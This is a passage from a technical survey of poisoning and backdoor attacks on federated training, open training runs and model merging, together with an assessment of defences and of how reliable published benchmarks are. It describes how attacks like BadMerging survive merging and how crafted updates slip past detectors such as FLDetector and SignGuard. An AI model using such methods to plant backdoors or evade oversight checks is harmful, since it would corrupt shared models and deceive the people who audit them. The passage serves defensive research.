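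Payment grows with the square of the score, which discourages people from splitting their hardware among many identities. If scores were proportional to computing power, one contributor with ten processors would earn 100 units, but ten contributors with one processor each would earn 10 units in total.

The loss test resembles filters that use trusted data, but it avoids one of their main weaknesses because the validator has the same kind of public text as the contributors. It still cannot rule out a backdoor, because the validator does not know the trigger.

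Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Each round combined updates from 15 contributors, but the validators could test the loss for only five, so most updates entered the model without that test that round. They acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape the scoring and that a single bad update may do damage before the score falls. They therefore rescale all updates to the same length. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine contributors and did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated.

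*Covenant-72B* also used Gauntlet, and scaled updates relative to their median length. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 had their updates used. The report lists suspected copying as one reason for rejection, but its participation figures do not separate suspected cheats from contributors who had technical faults or whose updates scored too low. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could take part, and this hardware requirement also made false identities expensive.

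The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023, scored 65.6%. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, the finished model scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. These results show that the open run produced a usable model, but they do not measure resistance to attack, because nobody planted known attackers and counted how many got through.

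*Agora* admits nodes through a central service that checks whether they run the official software. The service also assigns new nodes to parts of the model that need more of them, and limits how fast they join because they start with outdated parameters. Checking the software is weaker than checking the results, because a machine's owner may be able to change the program or its output after admission unless special hardware verifies the running program.

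Some systems add a financial penalty. Gauntlet's validators must deposit tokens, called a stake, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work. To deter someone who expects to gain $G$ by cheating, the stake $S$ must exceed $G/q$, where $q$ is the chance of detection. If cheating brings in 1,000 tokens and the chance of detection is 5%, the stake must exceed 20,000 tokens, but no stake deters an attack that nobody can detect. Validators can also have unequal power. In Lidin and colleagues' run, the validator with the largest stake published the list of selected contributors.

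### What agreement on a record proves

Gauntlet publishes its scores on a blockchain, a ledger that is copied across many computers and hard to change afterwards. Other systems use ledgers to replace the server. In *FedBGS* (Turazza, Pietri and colleagues, 2026), a program on the Ethereum blockchain registers clients and periodically picks one at random to assemble the full model. The full model is too large for the ledger, so the ledger stores only its hash, and clients check their downloaded copies against that hash.

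A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so on its own it does not support Turazza and colleagues' claim of "comprehensive protection against all types of attacks". If the randomly chosen client assembles a poisoned model and records its hash, every download will match. Changing one digit of a reused update also changes its hash, so comparing hashes on the ledger would not reveal the reuse. Any protection against harmful updates has to come from other parts of the system, such as its trimmed mean.

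Besides providing a permanent record, voting can determine which models nodes may average, as in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026).

1. Each node trains a model and signs a label with its identity, the training round and the model's hash.
2. Nodes pass models to their neighbours. The sender and the receiver both sign each accepted transfer.
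3. Some nodes, called full nodes, collect the signatures and reconstruct which models reached which nodes. Each full node calculates votes from this history by fixed rules, so nodes do not have to send separate votes.
4. A model becomes eligible when more than two thirds of the full nodes confirm its label. Each node then tests the eligible models it has received and averages those that pass.

The proof requires that fewer than a third of the full nodes, and fewer than a third of all nodes, be Byzantine. With six full nodes, a certificate that closes the round needs five signatures. Any two groups of five share at least four members, and at most one of these can be Byzantine. Since honest full nodes sign only one certificate per round, honest nodes cannot accept conflicting certificates.

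This helps against attackers who tell different neighbours different things. If the full nodes see two labels from the same node in one round, they exclude both. Honest nodes may still end up with different models because each averages only the models it has received.

Taherpour and Wang state that the agreement covers a model's origin, not its safety. A node can train on mislabeled data, or skip training and make up parameters, and still sign a valid label. To catch such models, nodes use statistical filters that check the length and direction of each change, then compare the model's outputs on private examples with those of the node's own previous model. These filters can make the same mistakes as the earlier ones, and the private examples do not contain a backdoor's trigger.

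Slow nodes can also delay the vote. In the default test with 15 nodes, a node was ready to finish a round only when it had received 11 eligible models. Two nodes were Byzantine and one resent old models, which left 12 valid models, so losing two more would have left too few. The proof that rounds finish therefore assumes that enough valid models arrive.

The tests were simulations with up to 100 nodes, and the paper describes no uneven split of the data. On handwritten digits with three Byzantine nodes among 15, accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 91.8% for gossip without a defence. Two older ledger systems that also test updates reached 96.5% and 96.7%. In another experiment, Taherpour and Wang counted 300 invalid models over 100 rounds. The system's statistical filters caught 288 of them (150 by the length of the change, 88 by its direction and 50 by the model's outputs), and the vote caught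 none.

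## Is merging finished models any safer?

Merging avoids some of the difficulties of open training runs. Contributors can train at any time and on any hardware, and whoever merges their checkpoints can take as long as necessary to inspect each one. However, the merged model still contains parameters from strangers, and inspection may not reveal a backdoor.

### Three ways to merge

Let $\theta_0$ be the base model and $\theta_i$ the checkpoint that contributor $i$ fine-tuned from it. The difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$ is the contributor's task vector. Weight averaging takes the mean of $n$ checkpoints, which is the same as adding the mean task vector to the base:

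$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \tau_i.$$

Task arithmetic replaces $1/n$ with a coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^n \tau_i.$$

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging works better for checkpoints trained on the same task. When the tasks differ, people usually use task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.3$, however many models they merge.

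TIES tries to reduce interference between task vectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, describe three steps.

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest values, regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect sign: for each parameter, choose the dominant sign, the one with the larger total.
3. Merge: average only the values with that sign, multiply the result by $\lambda$, and add it to the base.

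TIES offers no protection against a single contributor with a large value. Suppose three task vectors contain 0.4, 0.5 and −1 for one parameter, and all three values survive trimming. The negative total is larger in magnitude, so TIES discards both positive values and uses −1. The mean would be about −0.03 and the median 0.4.

Merging works only if the models share a starting point, as in McMahan and colleagues' test with digit recognisers. Networks that share the early part of their training can often be averaged without losing accuracy, a property called linear mode connectivity. Task vectors for different tasks tend to be nearly perpendicular, so adding one changes the model very little in the direction of another. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.042 between them. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found cosines of about 0.55 between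 task vectors for models trained on the same task.

### One contributor's influence

Suppose the base model has two parameters, (2, 1). An honest contributor submits (3, 1) and an attacker submits (2, 5), so their task vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 4). If the attacker's coefficient is $\lambda$, the second parameter of the merged model is $1 + 4\lambda$. Suppose the backdoor works whenever this parameter exceeds 2.5.

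| Merge | Attacker's coefficient | Second parameter | Backdoor works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's checkpoint alone | 1 | 5 | yes |
| Average of two | 0.5 | 3 | yes |
| Task arithmetic | 0.3 | 2.2 | no |
| Average of ten, nine of them honest | 0.1 | 1.4 | no |

The attacker can compensate with a larger change. A task vector of (0, 8) would survive task arithmetic, and one larger than (0, 15) would survive an average of ten. But a larger change is more likely to lower the checkpoint's ordinary accuracy, and then fewer people would merge it.

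Adding honest models reduces the attacker's coefficient only under averaging. With task arithmetic, the coefficient stays at 0.3 whether the merge combines two models or twenty.

### What changes compared with federated training

*Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tao, Mason and colleagues, 2024) points out that task arithmetic is the same calculation as one round of FedAvg in which the server multiplies the average update by $\lambda n$. With $n = 6$ models and $\lambda = 0.3$, the merged model moves 1.8 times as far from the base as a plain average would.

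Stragglers hardly matter in a merge, because a checkpoint finished in January can still be merged in June. But its base model may be outdated by then. Suppose the publisher in the example has replaced the base (2, 1) with (4, 1). Subtracting the new base from the honest checkpoint (3, 1) gives −1 for the first parameter instead of +1, so the merge would undo part of the publisher's improvement. Subtracting the old base gives the correct task vector, but the same change may no longer help at the new parameters.

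Defences that rely on an honest majority are much weaker in a merge. Allouah and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule is robust unless $n > 2f$, where $f$ of the $n$ contributors are attackers. Tolerating one attacker therefore takes at least three contributors, but Li and colleagues describe merging two models as the dominant practice. Even a large merge may have no relevant majority, because the contributors' tasks differ by design. If only one of six contributors submits a model for traffic signs, the other five checkpoints contain little evidence of whether it is correct.

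Client momentum doesn't help here either, because each contributor sends only one update. Tao and colleagues rule out most other federated methods for uneven data because those methods need several rounds, more training or extra datasets.

A single round also weakens the theory. For convex losses and equal amounts of training, the guarantee that Tao and colleagues adapt from FedAvg allows the merged model's average loss to exceed its minimum by the order of

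$$LD^2 + (L\zeta^2D^4)^{1/3},$$

plus terms for batch noise. Here $L$ bounds the curvature, $D$ is the distance from the base to the best joint model, and $\zeta^2$ is the mean squared length of the different tasks' gradients at that model. More rounds would shrink the first term. In a single merge it remains, and since the base model's own excess loss is at most $LD^2/2$, the bound does not prove that merging improves on the base at all. It does suggest why a good base helps. Halving $D$ reduces the first term to a quarter and the second to about 40%.

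Merging also has some advantages against attackers. An attacker has only one chance to influence the model. It usually does not know the other checkpoints, so it cannot calculate the vector that would let it control the result of a plain average. The attacker in *BadMerging* also does not know which merging method or coefficients the victim will use.

### A backdoor that survives merging

Zhang, Chi and colleagues first tested older backdoors on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. They merged six checkpoints fine-tuned for different tasks, including recognising cars, pets and traffic signs. The attacker supplied the checkpoint fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. A standard backdoor called BadNets worked on every triggered image before merging but on at most 5% afterwards. Its effect depended on the attacker's full task vector, and merging scaled that vector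 down.

Their attack, BadMerging, is meant to work at any merging coefficient. The attacker designs a small patch that already tends to mislead the public base model, and the malicious checkpoint strengthens this effect. The table gives average accuracy on all six tasks and attack success on CIFAR-100. RegMean sets the weights to keep each layer's outputs close to those of the original models, and AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for each layer from unlabelled data.

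| Merging method | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one malicious | BadNets success | BadMerging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 76.5% | 76.4% | 5.0% | 98.1% |
| TIES | 75.0% | 74.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| RegMean | 77.5% | 77.6% | 1.2% | 96.7% |
| AdaMerging | 82.7% | 82.8% | 3.8% | 99.5% |

The base model's accuracy was 59.1%, so merging was clearly useful, and the malicious checkpoint did not noticeably reduce the benefit.

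The number of models made little difference under task arithmetic. BadMerging succeeded on 100% of triggered images when two models were merged, 99.9% with four, 98.1% with six and 92.5% with eight. The attacker's coefficient was 0.3 throughout, so the decline must come from interference from the other task vectors. Using a larger version of CLIP lowered success rates by about eight to ten percentage points.

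Attackers can also target tasks that other people's models contribute. In one test, the attacker again submitted a CIFAR-100 checkpoint, but its patch made the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs 99.1% of the time. The attacker needed only five pictures of stop signs. The traffic-sign model did not contain this backdoor before the merge.

Leaving out the malicious checkpoint does not fully stop the attack, because the patch exploits a weakness in the base model. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues merged only the five honest checkpoints, none of which had been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the patch still worked on 96.4% of CIFAR-100 images. Adding an honestly trained CIFAR-100 checkpoint would help considerably. When the attack used the patch without a backdoored checkpoint, its success rate fell to 18.2% with task arithmetic and 52.3% with TIES.

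Inspecting the models did not reliably reveal the attack. Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger, gave backdoored models an average anomaly score of 1.2, below its alarm threshold of 2. Three other defences also failed. Li and colleagues showed that models that each look safe can merge into an unsafe one, so even a perfect test of individual checkpoints would be insufficient.

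### Diluting a backdoor or subtracting it

Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). They average a suspicious model with others from public collections, expecting this to weaken its backdoor. The other models may contain backdoors too, as long as they respond to different triggers. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack but must find enough compatible models.

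Pawlak and colleagues tested dilution under favourable conditions by averaging ten CLIP checkpoints for the same task, nine of them clean, so the attacker's coefficient was only 0.1. Averaging almost eliminated the BadNets backdoor but not the BadMerging one. They also built a stronger attack by combining several backdoors into one checkpoint.

Their own defence subtracts an estimated backdoor direction from the merged model. The defender plants a simple backdoor in a model of its own and computes

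$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}},$$

where both models have the same task. It then subtracts a multiple of $v$ during merging. This requires access to the base model and some data for training the two models, but no knowledge of the attacker's trigger, target or dataset. The table shows attack success rates after averaging ten models, with and without subtracting a vector from a BadNets backdoor.

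| Attack | CIFAR-100, averaged | CIFAR-100, with subtraction | ImageNet-100, averaged | ImageNet-100, with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | – | 0.3% | – |
| BadMerging | 27.3% | 16.6% | 84.0% | 65.3% |
| Stronger version of BadMerging | 97.2% | 89.2% | 99.99% | 99.89% |

When all ten models were honest, accuracy on ordinary images was 89.7% on CIFAR-100 and 85.9% on ImageNet-100. Each of the three attacks changed these figures by less than 0.1 percentage points. Subtraction lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points in these tests.

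The defence by Pawlak and colleagues assumes that the unknown backdoor vector points in roughly the same direction as the defender's, although they call it assumption-free. They measured cosines of 0.50 to 0.67 between backdoor vectors from BadMerging and BadNets. At these cosines, subtracting the best multiple of one vector from the other still leaves 75% to 86% of the second vector's length. This may explain why the defence weakened BadMerging without removing it.

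BadMerging's result on CIFAR-100 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Zhang, Chi and colleagues had reported success rates above 90% when they averaged models for the same task, so dilution may depend on how the contributors train.

Merging can therefore remove some backdoors and spread others. A backdoor that exists only in one checkpoint fades when that checkpoint's coefficient is small. BadMerging is harder to dilute because part of its effect comes from the base model, which has a coefficient of 1 in all the merging formulas. Adding more honest checkpoints reduces the attacker's contribution but leaves the shared base in place. Even a backdoor without help from the base can partly survive. The stronger version of BadNets worked on 12% of CIFAR-100 images and 29% of ImageNet-100 images at a coefficient of 0.1.

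### Shrinking suspicious blocks

In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. An attacker plants a backdoor to make the model produce a chosen picture when the starting noise contains a trigger. The researchers averaged two checkpoints with equal weights in 14 cases, covering four attacks and two image datasets. In each case, one or both checkpoints had a backdoor.

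Plain averaging removed the backdoor in 10 of the 14 cases, even though each checkpoint had a coefficient of 0.5. In the other four, the attack succeeded 100%, 100%, 48% and 0.2% of the time. The three high rates came from BadMerging.

Their defence, DiffSafeMerge, reduces the influence of suspicious parts of each checkpoint.

1. It removes one block of layers from one contributor's task vector and measures how the merged model's output changes, first on ordinary noisy images and then on images with added disturbances.
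2. It gives the block a high suspicion score if the disturbances amplify its effect in a similar way at different merge ratios. It lowers the score if removing the block makes ordinary outputs worse.
3. It shrinks suspicious blocks towards the base model.
4. It tries several strengths of shrinkage and uses the strongest that raises the loss on clean images by no more than 2%.

If $\alpha_i$ is contributor $i$'s intended coefficient, $a_{i,g}$ its suspicion score for block $g$, and $\eta$ the strength, the merged block is

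$$\theta^{(g)} = \theta_0^{(g)} + \sum_i \alpha_i(1-\eta a_{i,g})\,\tau_i^{(g)},$$

with a limit on the total reduction. In the two-parameter example, suppose each parameter is a block and the attacker's block has a score of 1. With $\eta = 0.75$, the attacker's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the second parameter from 3 to 1.5, which disables the backdoor. If the method suspected the honest contributor's block instead, it would remove three quarters of a useful change. It does not give the removed weight to the other checkpoint, since that might also be malicious.

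The defender needs all the checkpoints, the intended coefficients, a trusted and independently stored base model, and a few clean images. Zhang, Guo and colleagues used eight images for CIFAR-10 and four for CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces. The defender does not need to know the trigger or which checkpoint is malicious.

No attack succeeded after DiffSafeMerge in any of the 14 cases, but only two of these cases independently tested whether it removes surviving backdoors. In ten, the attack had already failed, and the researchers had used the two cases with 100% success to choose the method's settings. In one of the remaining two, the attack had worked just 0.2% of the time before DiffSafeMerge was applied.

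The two cases with 100% success were also easy to notice. Their ordinary images were so poor that a defender could have rejected both merges without looking for a backdoor. FID, the usual measure of image quality, compares generated images with real ones, and lower values are better. Plain merges on CIFAR-10 scored about 430 in these two cases and between about 46 and 50 in the others.

Further tests on one of these two cases raise doubts that the suspicion scores are necessary. Each of the following methods reduced attack success to zero.

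| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| DiffSafeMerge | 57.1 |
| Shrinking everything by the same factor | 51.7 |
| Shrinking randomly chosen blocks | 56.0 to 94.6 |
| Using only the base model | 52.4 |

Uniform shrinkage and the base model both worked as well as DiffSafeMerge and gave slightly better images. The base model did so well because the contributors' fine-tuning had added little image quality. Merging two clean checkpoints improved FID only from 50.9 to 50.4. These tests therefore cannot show whether DiffSafeMerge would preserve a skill that a contributor had added.

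DiffSafeMerge was also sensitive to its settings. In the same case, using 16 clean images instead of eight brought attack success back to 100%. Image quality on CelebA-HQ was uneven. In one case, DiffSafeMerge worsened FID from 248 to 340, even though plain averaging had already removed the backdoor.

### Medians and clipping on task vectors

Defending a merge with robust aggregation rules can discard the task-specific changes that the merge is supposed to combine. Suppose three honest contributors have the task vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the merged model is the same as the base model. The trimmed mean gives the same result. Real task vectors overlap more, so these rules may not discard everything.

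Tao and colleagues merged eight CLIP checkpoints, each fine-tuned for a different task, using two robust rules, the coordinate-wise median and centred clipping around the base model. They wanted to handle differences in tasks and training settings, and the test included no attackers. The table shows the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of each separate fine-tuned model's.

| Merging method | Average of eight tasks | Traffic signs | House numbers |
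|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 67.3% | 41.0% | 78.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 74.6% | 67.1% | 56.7% |
| Centred clipping | 74.8% | 73.9% | 58.5% |
| Task arithmetic, same training settings for all | 77.3% | 69.5% | 80.3% |

Both rules raised average accuracy by more than seven points but lowered accuracy on house numbers by at least 20, possibly because the house-number checkpoint had moved unusually far from the base and both rules treated its large changes as outliers. When contributors used the same learning rate and number of training steps, ordinary task arithmetic did better on average than either robust rule and kept its accuracy on house numbers.

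Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 247 combinations of two or more of the eight checkpoints. Clipping gave higher average accuracy than task arithmetic in 91.5% of these merges, and the median did so in 67.6%. Clipping may be the safer choice for honest models because it shortens a large task vector without changing its direction.

*Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging* (2025) uses the geometric median to merge several hospitals' models for detecting heart defects in fetal ultrasound videos. It then adjusts each hospital's influence according to its model's distance from that median. This is meant to limit the effect of small or biased datasets and incorrect labels, but a hospital with unusual but correct data could also lose influence if its model is far from the median.

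No one appears to have published a test of the median, trimmed mean or centred clipping on task vectors from malicious contributors. These rules would be most promising for merging many checkpoints for the same task, such as Pawlak and colleagues' ten models. If nine of the ten contributors were honest, the median would limit the attacker to small changes within the range of the honest contributors' values, as in federated training. But no rule that only combines task vectors can repair a weakness in the base model.

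## How far can the published tests be trusted?

Most of the results so far come from tests by a method's own developers, who chose the attacks, the data and often the settings of competing methods. Competitors are not neutral either, as the two conflicting evaluations of Kardam showed. Shared test frameworks test many methods under the same conditions, but the people who build them often include their own methods in the comparison.

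### What the frameworks cover

ByzFL, the library by González and colleagues, runs a series of experiments from one configuration file, which sets the number of clients, the data split, the attack and the aggregation rule. It offers ten robust rules, including MultiKrum, the medians, centred clipping and MDA, and can apply bucketing, NNM or clipping before aggregating. Clients can hold similar or uneven data. The attacks include sign flipping, label flipping and the two from 2019.

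For the 2019 attacks, ByzFL can try several strengths and use the one that moves the aggregation rule's output furthest from the honest average. This adapts the attack to the defence, but the largest error in one round may not do the most harm over many rounds, because the harm also depends on the error's direction.

For each rule, ByzFL reports the highest accuracy reached during training under the worst attack. This is generous, because if accuracy reaches 70% in round 50 and then collapses to 10%, the score is still 70%.

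In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) compared six rules under six attacks in about 1,500 training runs. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and motion data from the phones of 30 volunteers, and up to 40% of clients were attackers. They found that the way clients train can matter as much as the defence. On Fashion-MNIST, sign flipping did little harm when clients sent single gradients, even with 30% attackers. When clients took 20 local steps per round, as in FedAvg, sign flipping by 15% of clients was enough to defeat four of the six rules. The attack from *A Little Is Enough*, by contrast, did more harm when clients sent single gradients.

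The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack, with 20% attackers. DnC removes whole updates that it classifies as outliers, and ClippedClustering clips updates before clustering them.

| Rule | No momentum | Server momentum | Client momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.5% | 59.9% | 85.9% |
| ClippedClustering | 73.2% | 41.5% | 83.1% |
| DnC | 68.6% | 50.0% | 83.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.7% | 41.3% | 81.7% |
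| Coordinate-wise median | 27.9% | 14.3% | 52.2% |

Every rule did better with client momentum and worse with server momentum, which fits the earlier argument that the server needs a history of each client. Plain averaging did best in all three columns, as it had in the attack's original test. Li and colleagues found ClippedClustering the most reliable rule across all attacks, but they also developed it.

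*Blades* and FLPoison both assume a central server, and neither simulates late updates. In *Blades*, every client takes part in every round. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes FLPoison, a larger framework that covers 15 attacks and 17 defences. It adds backdoors, but its three training algorithms also work in rounds with a server. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) retests server-based rules without a server, giving nodes up to two malicious neighbours. Some attacks stopped both plain averaging and the trimmed mean from converging. That comparison, too, comes from researchers proposing their own method.

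### Are the attackers in these tests realistic?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that papers assume far too many attackers. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients, a common assumption, would control 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only falsify data and 0.01% for those who break into devices and send arbitrary updates, based on surveys and discussions with experts. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, controlling even 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before the cost of running the attack.

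The tests of these shares used between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, and the server selected 25 to 50 of them per round. The FEMNIST dataset contains handwritten characters sorted by writer, and the Purchase dataset contains shopping records. The paper's introduction gives the following results for plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
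|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With a robust rule, the loss at these shares was at most one percentage point. Norm clipping, which needs little more computation than averaging, protected the model about as well as MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that simple defences are enough for production systems.

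The results for plain averaging are weaker evidence than they seem. If 0.01% of clients are attackers and the server invites 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker, but the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is 99.3%. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a single extreme update prevents any further learning. However, they measured the highest accuracy over all rounds, so a model ruined in round 300 would keep its best score from the earlier rounds. The figures are also inconsistent, because a later part of the paper gives a loss of about two points, not ten, for false updates on FEMNIST. In the CIFAR-10 test, 0.01% of the 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the attackers cannot have been a fixed set of that size.

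The results for robust rules do not have the first problem. In a 5,000-round test where 0.1% of clients sent false updates, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five points.

The argument also covers only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors, and it assumes that the operator has already prevented Sybil identities. For small groups of hospitals or banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. But if an attacker compromised one of ten hospitals, 10% of the participants would be Byzantine. Open training runs have neither contracts nor many participants. *Covenant-72B* used updates from an average of 16.9 contributors per round, so a single attacker among them would have made up about 6% of the contributors.

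Later evidence partly supports the argument for phones. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on posts by about 300,000 users of the website Stack Overflow, treating each user as a client. The attack seriously damaged plain averaging when 20% of clients (60,000 users) were attackers, but had no effect when fewer than 2% were. At 2%, nearly two thirds of rounds with 50 clients would include an attacker, so luck in choosing clients cannot explain the lack of effect. The server's optimiser, Adam, may have limited the damage, because it adjusts each parameter's step to the size of recent updates. The study also shares two authors with the earlier one, so it is not independent confirmation.

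### Design choices that decide the result

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and counted how often their tests made certain choices.

| Choice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) as test data | about 30% |
| Similar data for all clients | about 50% |
| Single gradients instead of several local steps | about 40% |
| Only simple attacks, such as sign or label flipping | about 40% |
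| Very many clients, few of them per round | 24% |
| Accuracy reported for individual clients | 4% |

A defence can pass tests against standard attacks but fail against an attack designed to evade it. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the change in the model, then bans clients whose updates differ too much from the predictions. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, it detected every attacker that used a standard attack. Khan and colleagues then had attackers send the predicted update plus a shift no longer than a typical prediction error. When 20% of clients were attackers and each client took several local steps, FLDetector missed every attacker on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it missed two thirds of them and banned 17% of the honest clients.

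The attack works because each prediction starts from what the client last sent. Suppose the model is barely changing, the honest update is 1, and the server tolerates a difference of 0.3. The attacker sends 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and then −0.2. Each update is close enough to the prediction to be accepted, but by the fourth round the attacker is pushing the model in the wrong direction. *Blades* reports a similar case with SignGuard, a defence that checks the proportion of positive and negative values in an update. SignGuard stopped two standard attacks, but attackers got past it by changing their updates without changing that proportion.

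**Giving the defence the number of attackers.** According to *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, most robust rules need an estimate of the Byzantine share that is not too low. Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two attackers send 100. A trimmed mean that removes the two lowest and two highest values returns 4, close to the honest average of 3. If the server is set for only one attacker and removes one value at each end, it returns 22.8.

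Experimenters know how many attackers they are simulating and often give that number to the aggregation rule. ByzFL's example code, for instance, uses the same variable for the number of simulated attackers and the number that the trimmed mean expects. In a real deployment, the operator has to guess, and a guess that is too high makes the rule discard more information from honest clients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses the error from guessing too low and too high.

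Some published tests tune a method with information that a real server would lack. Suppose one clipping radius gives 80% accuracy under attack A and 40% under attack B, while another gives 45% and 75%. A paper that picks the best radius for each attack can report 80% and 75%. An operator must choose before knowing the attack, and can guarantee only 45%, by using the second radius. Some methods need such information by design. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) points out that, among rules whose error does not grow with the size of the model, the most efficient ones assume that the server can somehow compute the variance of the honest updates. Even Khan and colleagues tuned their settings for the standard image datasets on validation data pooled from all clients, which a real server would not see.

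Testing only on easy data can make a defence look safer than it is. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 20% attackers, who pushed each parameter in the direction opposite to the sign of the honest average. When clients took several local steps, accuracy fell by at most about two points on handwritten digits but by as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10.

Two ways of splitting data unevenly, both called "non-IID" in papers, can also give very different results. One common method divides clients into groups and gives each group mostly one class, so clients within a group have similar data and their honest updates stay close together. A Dirichlet split makes individual clients differ. In Khan and colleagues' most uneven settings on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean reached 84% with groups and 86% with the Dirichlet split when nobody attacked. Under attack, it reached 75% with groups and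 59% with the Dirichlet split.

In a test with only 20 clients that all report every round, the server can build up a history for each client. Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector, which relies on such histories, incompatible with federations of phones, where most clients rarely return. The same concern applies to client momentum and to methods that predict missing updates. Tests of asynchronous methods usually draw delays at random, so they leave out clients that are slow in every round and also have unusual data.

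### What average accuracy hides

If a model gets every example of one class wrong and all others right, its accuracy is 90% when that class is one of ten equally common classes. When the class makes up 1% of the test examples, the model's accuracy is 99%.

Khan and colleagues measured a less extreme case on CIFAR-10. They removed 90% of the training images from every class but one and trained with the trimmed mean. The table compares overall accuracy with the mean of the ten classes' accuracies, which counts every class equally.

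| Training data | Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall, and mean of classes | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| One common class | Overall | 68% | 48% |
| One common class | Mean of classes | 52% | 27% |

The attack did less harm when one class dominated, judged by overall accuracy. The model's overall accuracy was 42.7%, but its average accuracy across the classes was 27%. The overall figure was higher because accuracy on the common class was still 64.3%.

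Averages over clients can also mislead. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients were below 66%. A defence could also improve the average by ignoring the clients with the most unusual data. Only 4% of the reviewed papers reported the figures needed to detect this.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Karimireddy and colleagues use a definition of robustness under which protection adds no error when the Byzantine share is zero, but the server does not know the true share. Allouah and colleagues note that the share in that definition is an upper bound, which may be higher than the true share.

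A server that allows for $\hat f$ attackers among $n$ clients can lose accuracy even if all of them are honest. The lower bound from Yang, Shi and Li described earlier implies that its squared error can be at least $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$ times the squared spread of the updates. With 100 clients, this factor is 0.11 for ten expected attackers, 0.25 for 20 and 0.67 for 40. Some rules are also more sensitive to noise than averaging is, even when clients have similar data. If honest values follow a bell curve, the median of many clients has about 1.57 times the variance of their average, so the server would need about 57% more clients for the same precision.

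Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, with the data split unevenly among 1,000 clients. There were apparently no attackers, since plain averaging reached its usual 86.6% accuracy. Compared with plain averaging, MultiKrum lost 0.4 percentage points, a method based on the geometric median 2.0, the coordinate-wise median 2.4 and Bulyan 5.5. Krum lost 39.7 points, probably because it keeps only one client's update per round and each client had only about 50 images. Norm clipping and the trimmed mean lost nothing, but the trimmed mean's result may reflect only its settings, because when it is set for zero attackers it removes nothing and equals the plain average.

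The losses for the geometric and coordinate-wise medians lie between those that Karimireddy and colleagues found in two tests on digits without attackers. In those tests, the two rules lost 0.2 and 1.1 points when clients had similar data, but 16 and 18 points when each client held only some of the digits. The loss from using a robust rule can therefore depend heavily on how much honest clients' data differ, so a single figure for a rule is hard to interpret without knowing how the data were split among clients.

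### Attackers, delay and uneven data in one test

None of the independent comparisons described here combines attackers, real delay and non-IID data. *Blades* comes closest, with attackers and non-IID data but no delay.

Gao and colleagues' test of their own method, SecureAFL, comes closest overall. It combined all three and included an attack adapted to the defence. But the delays were randomly generated, and the data split was the grouped kind, which Khan and colleagues found easier to defend in their test.
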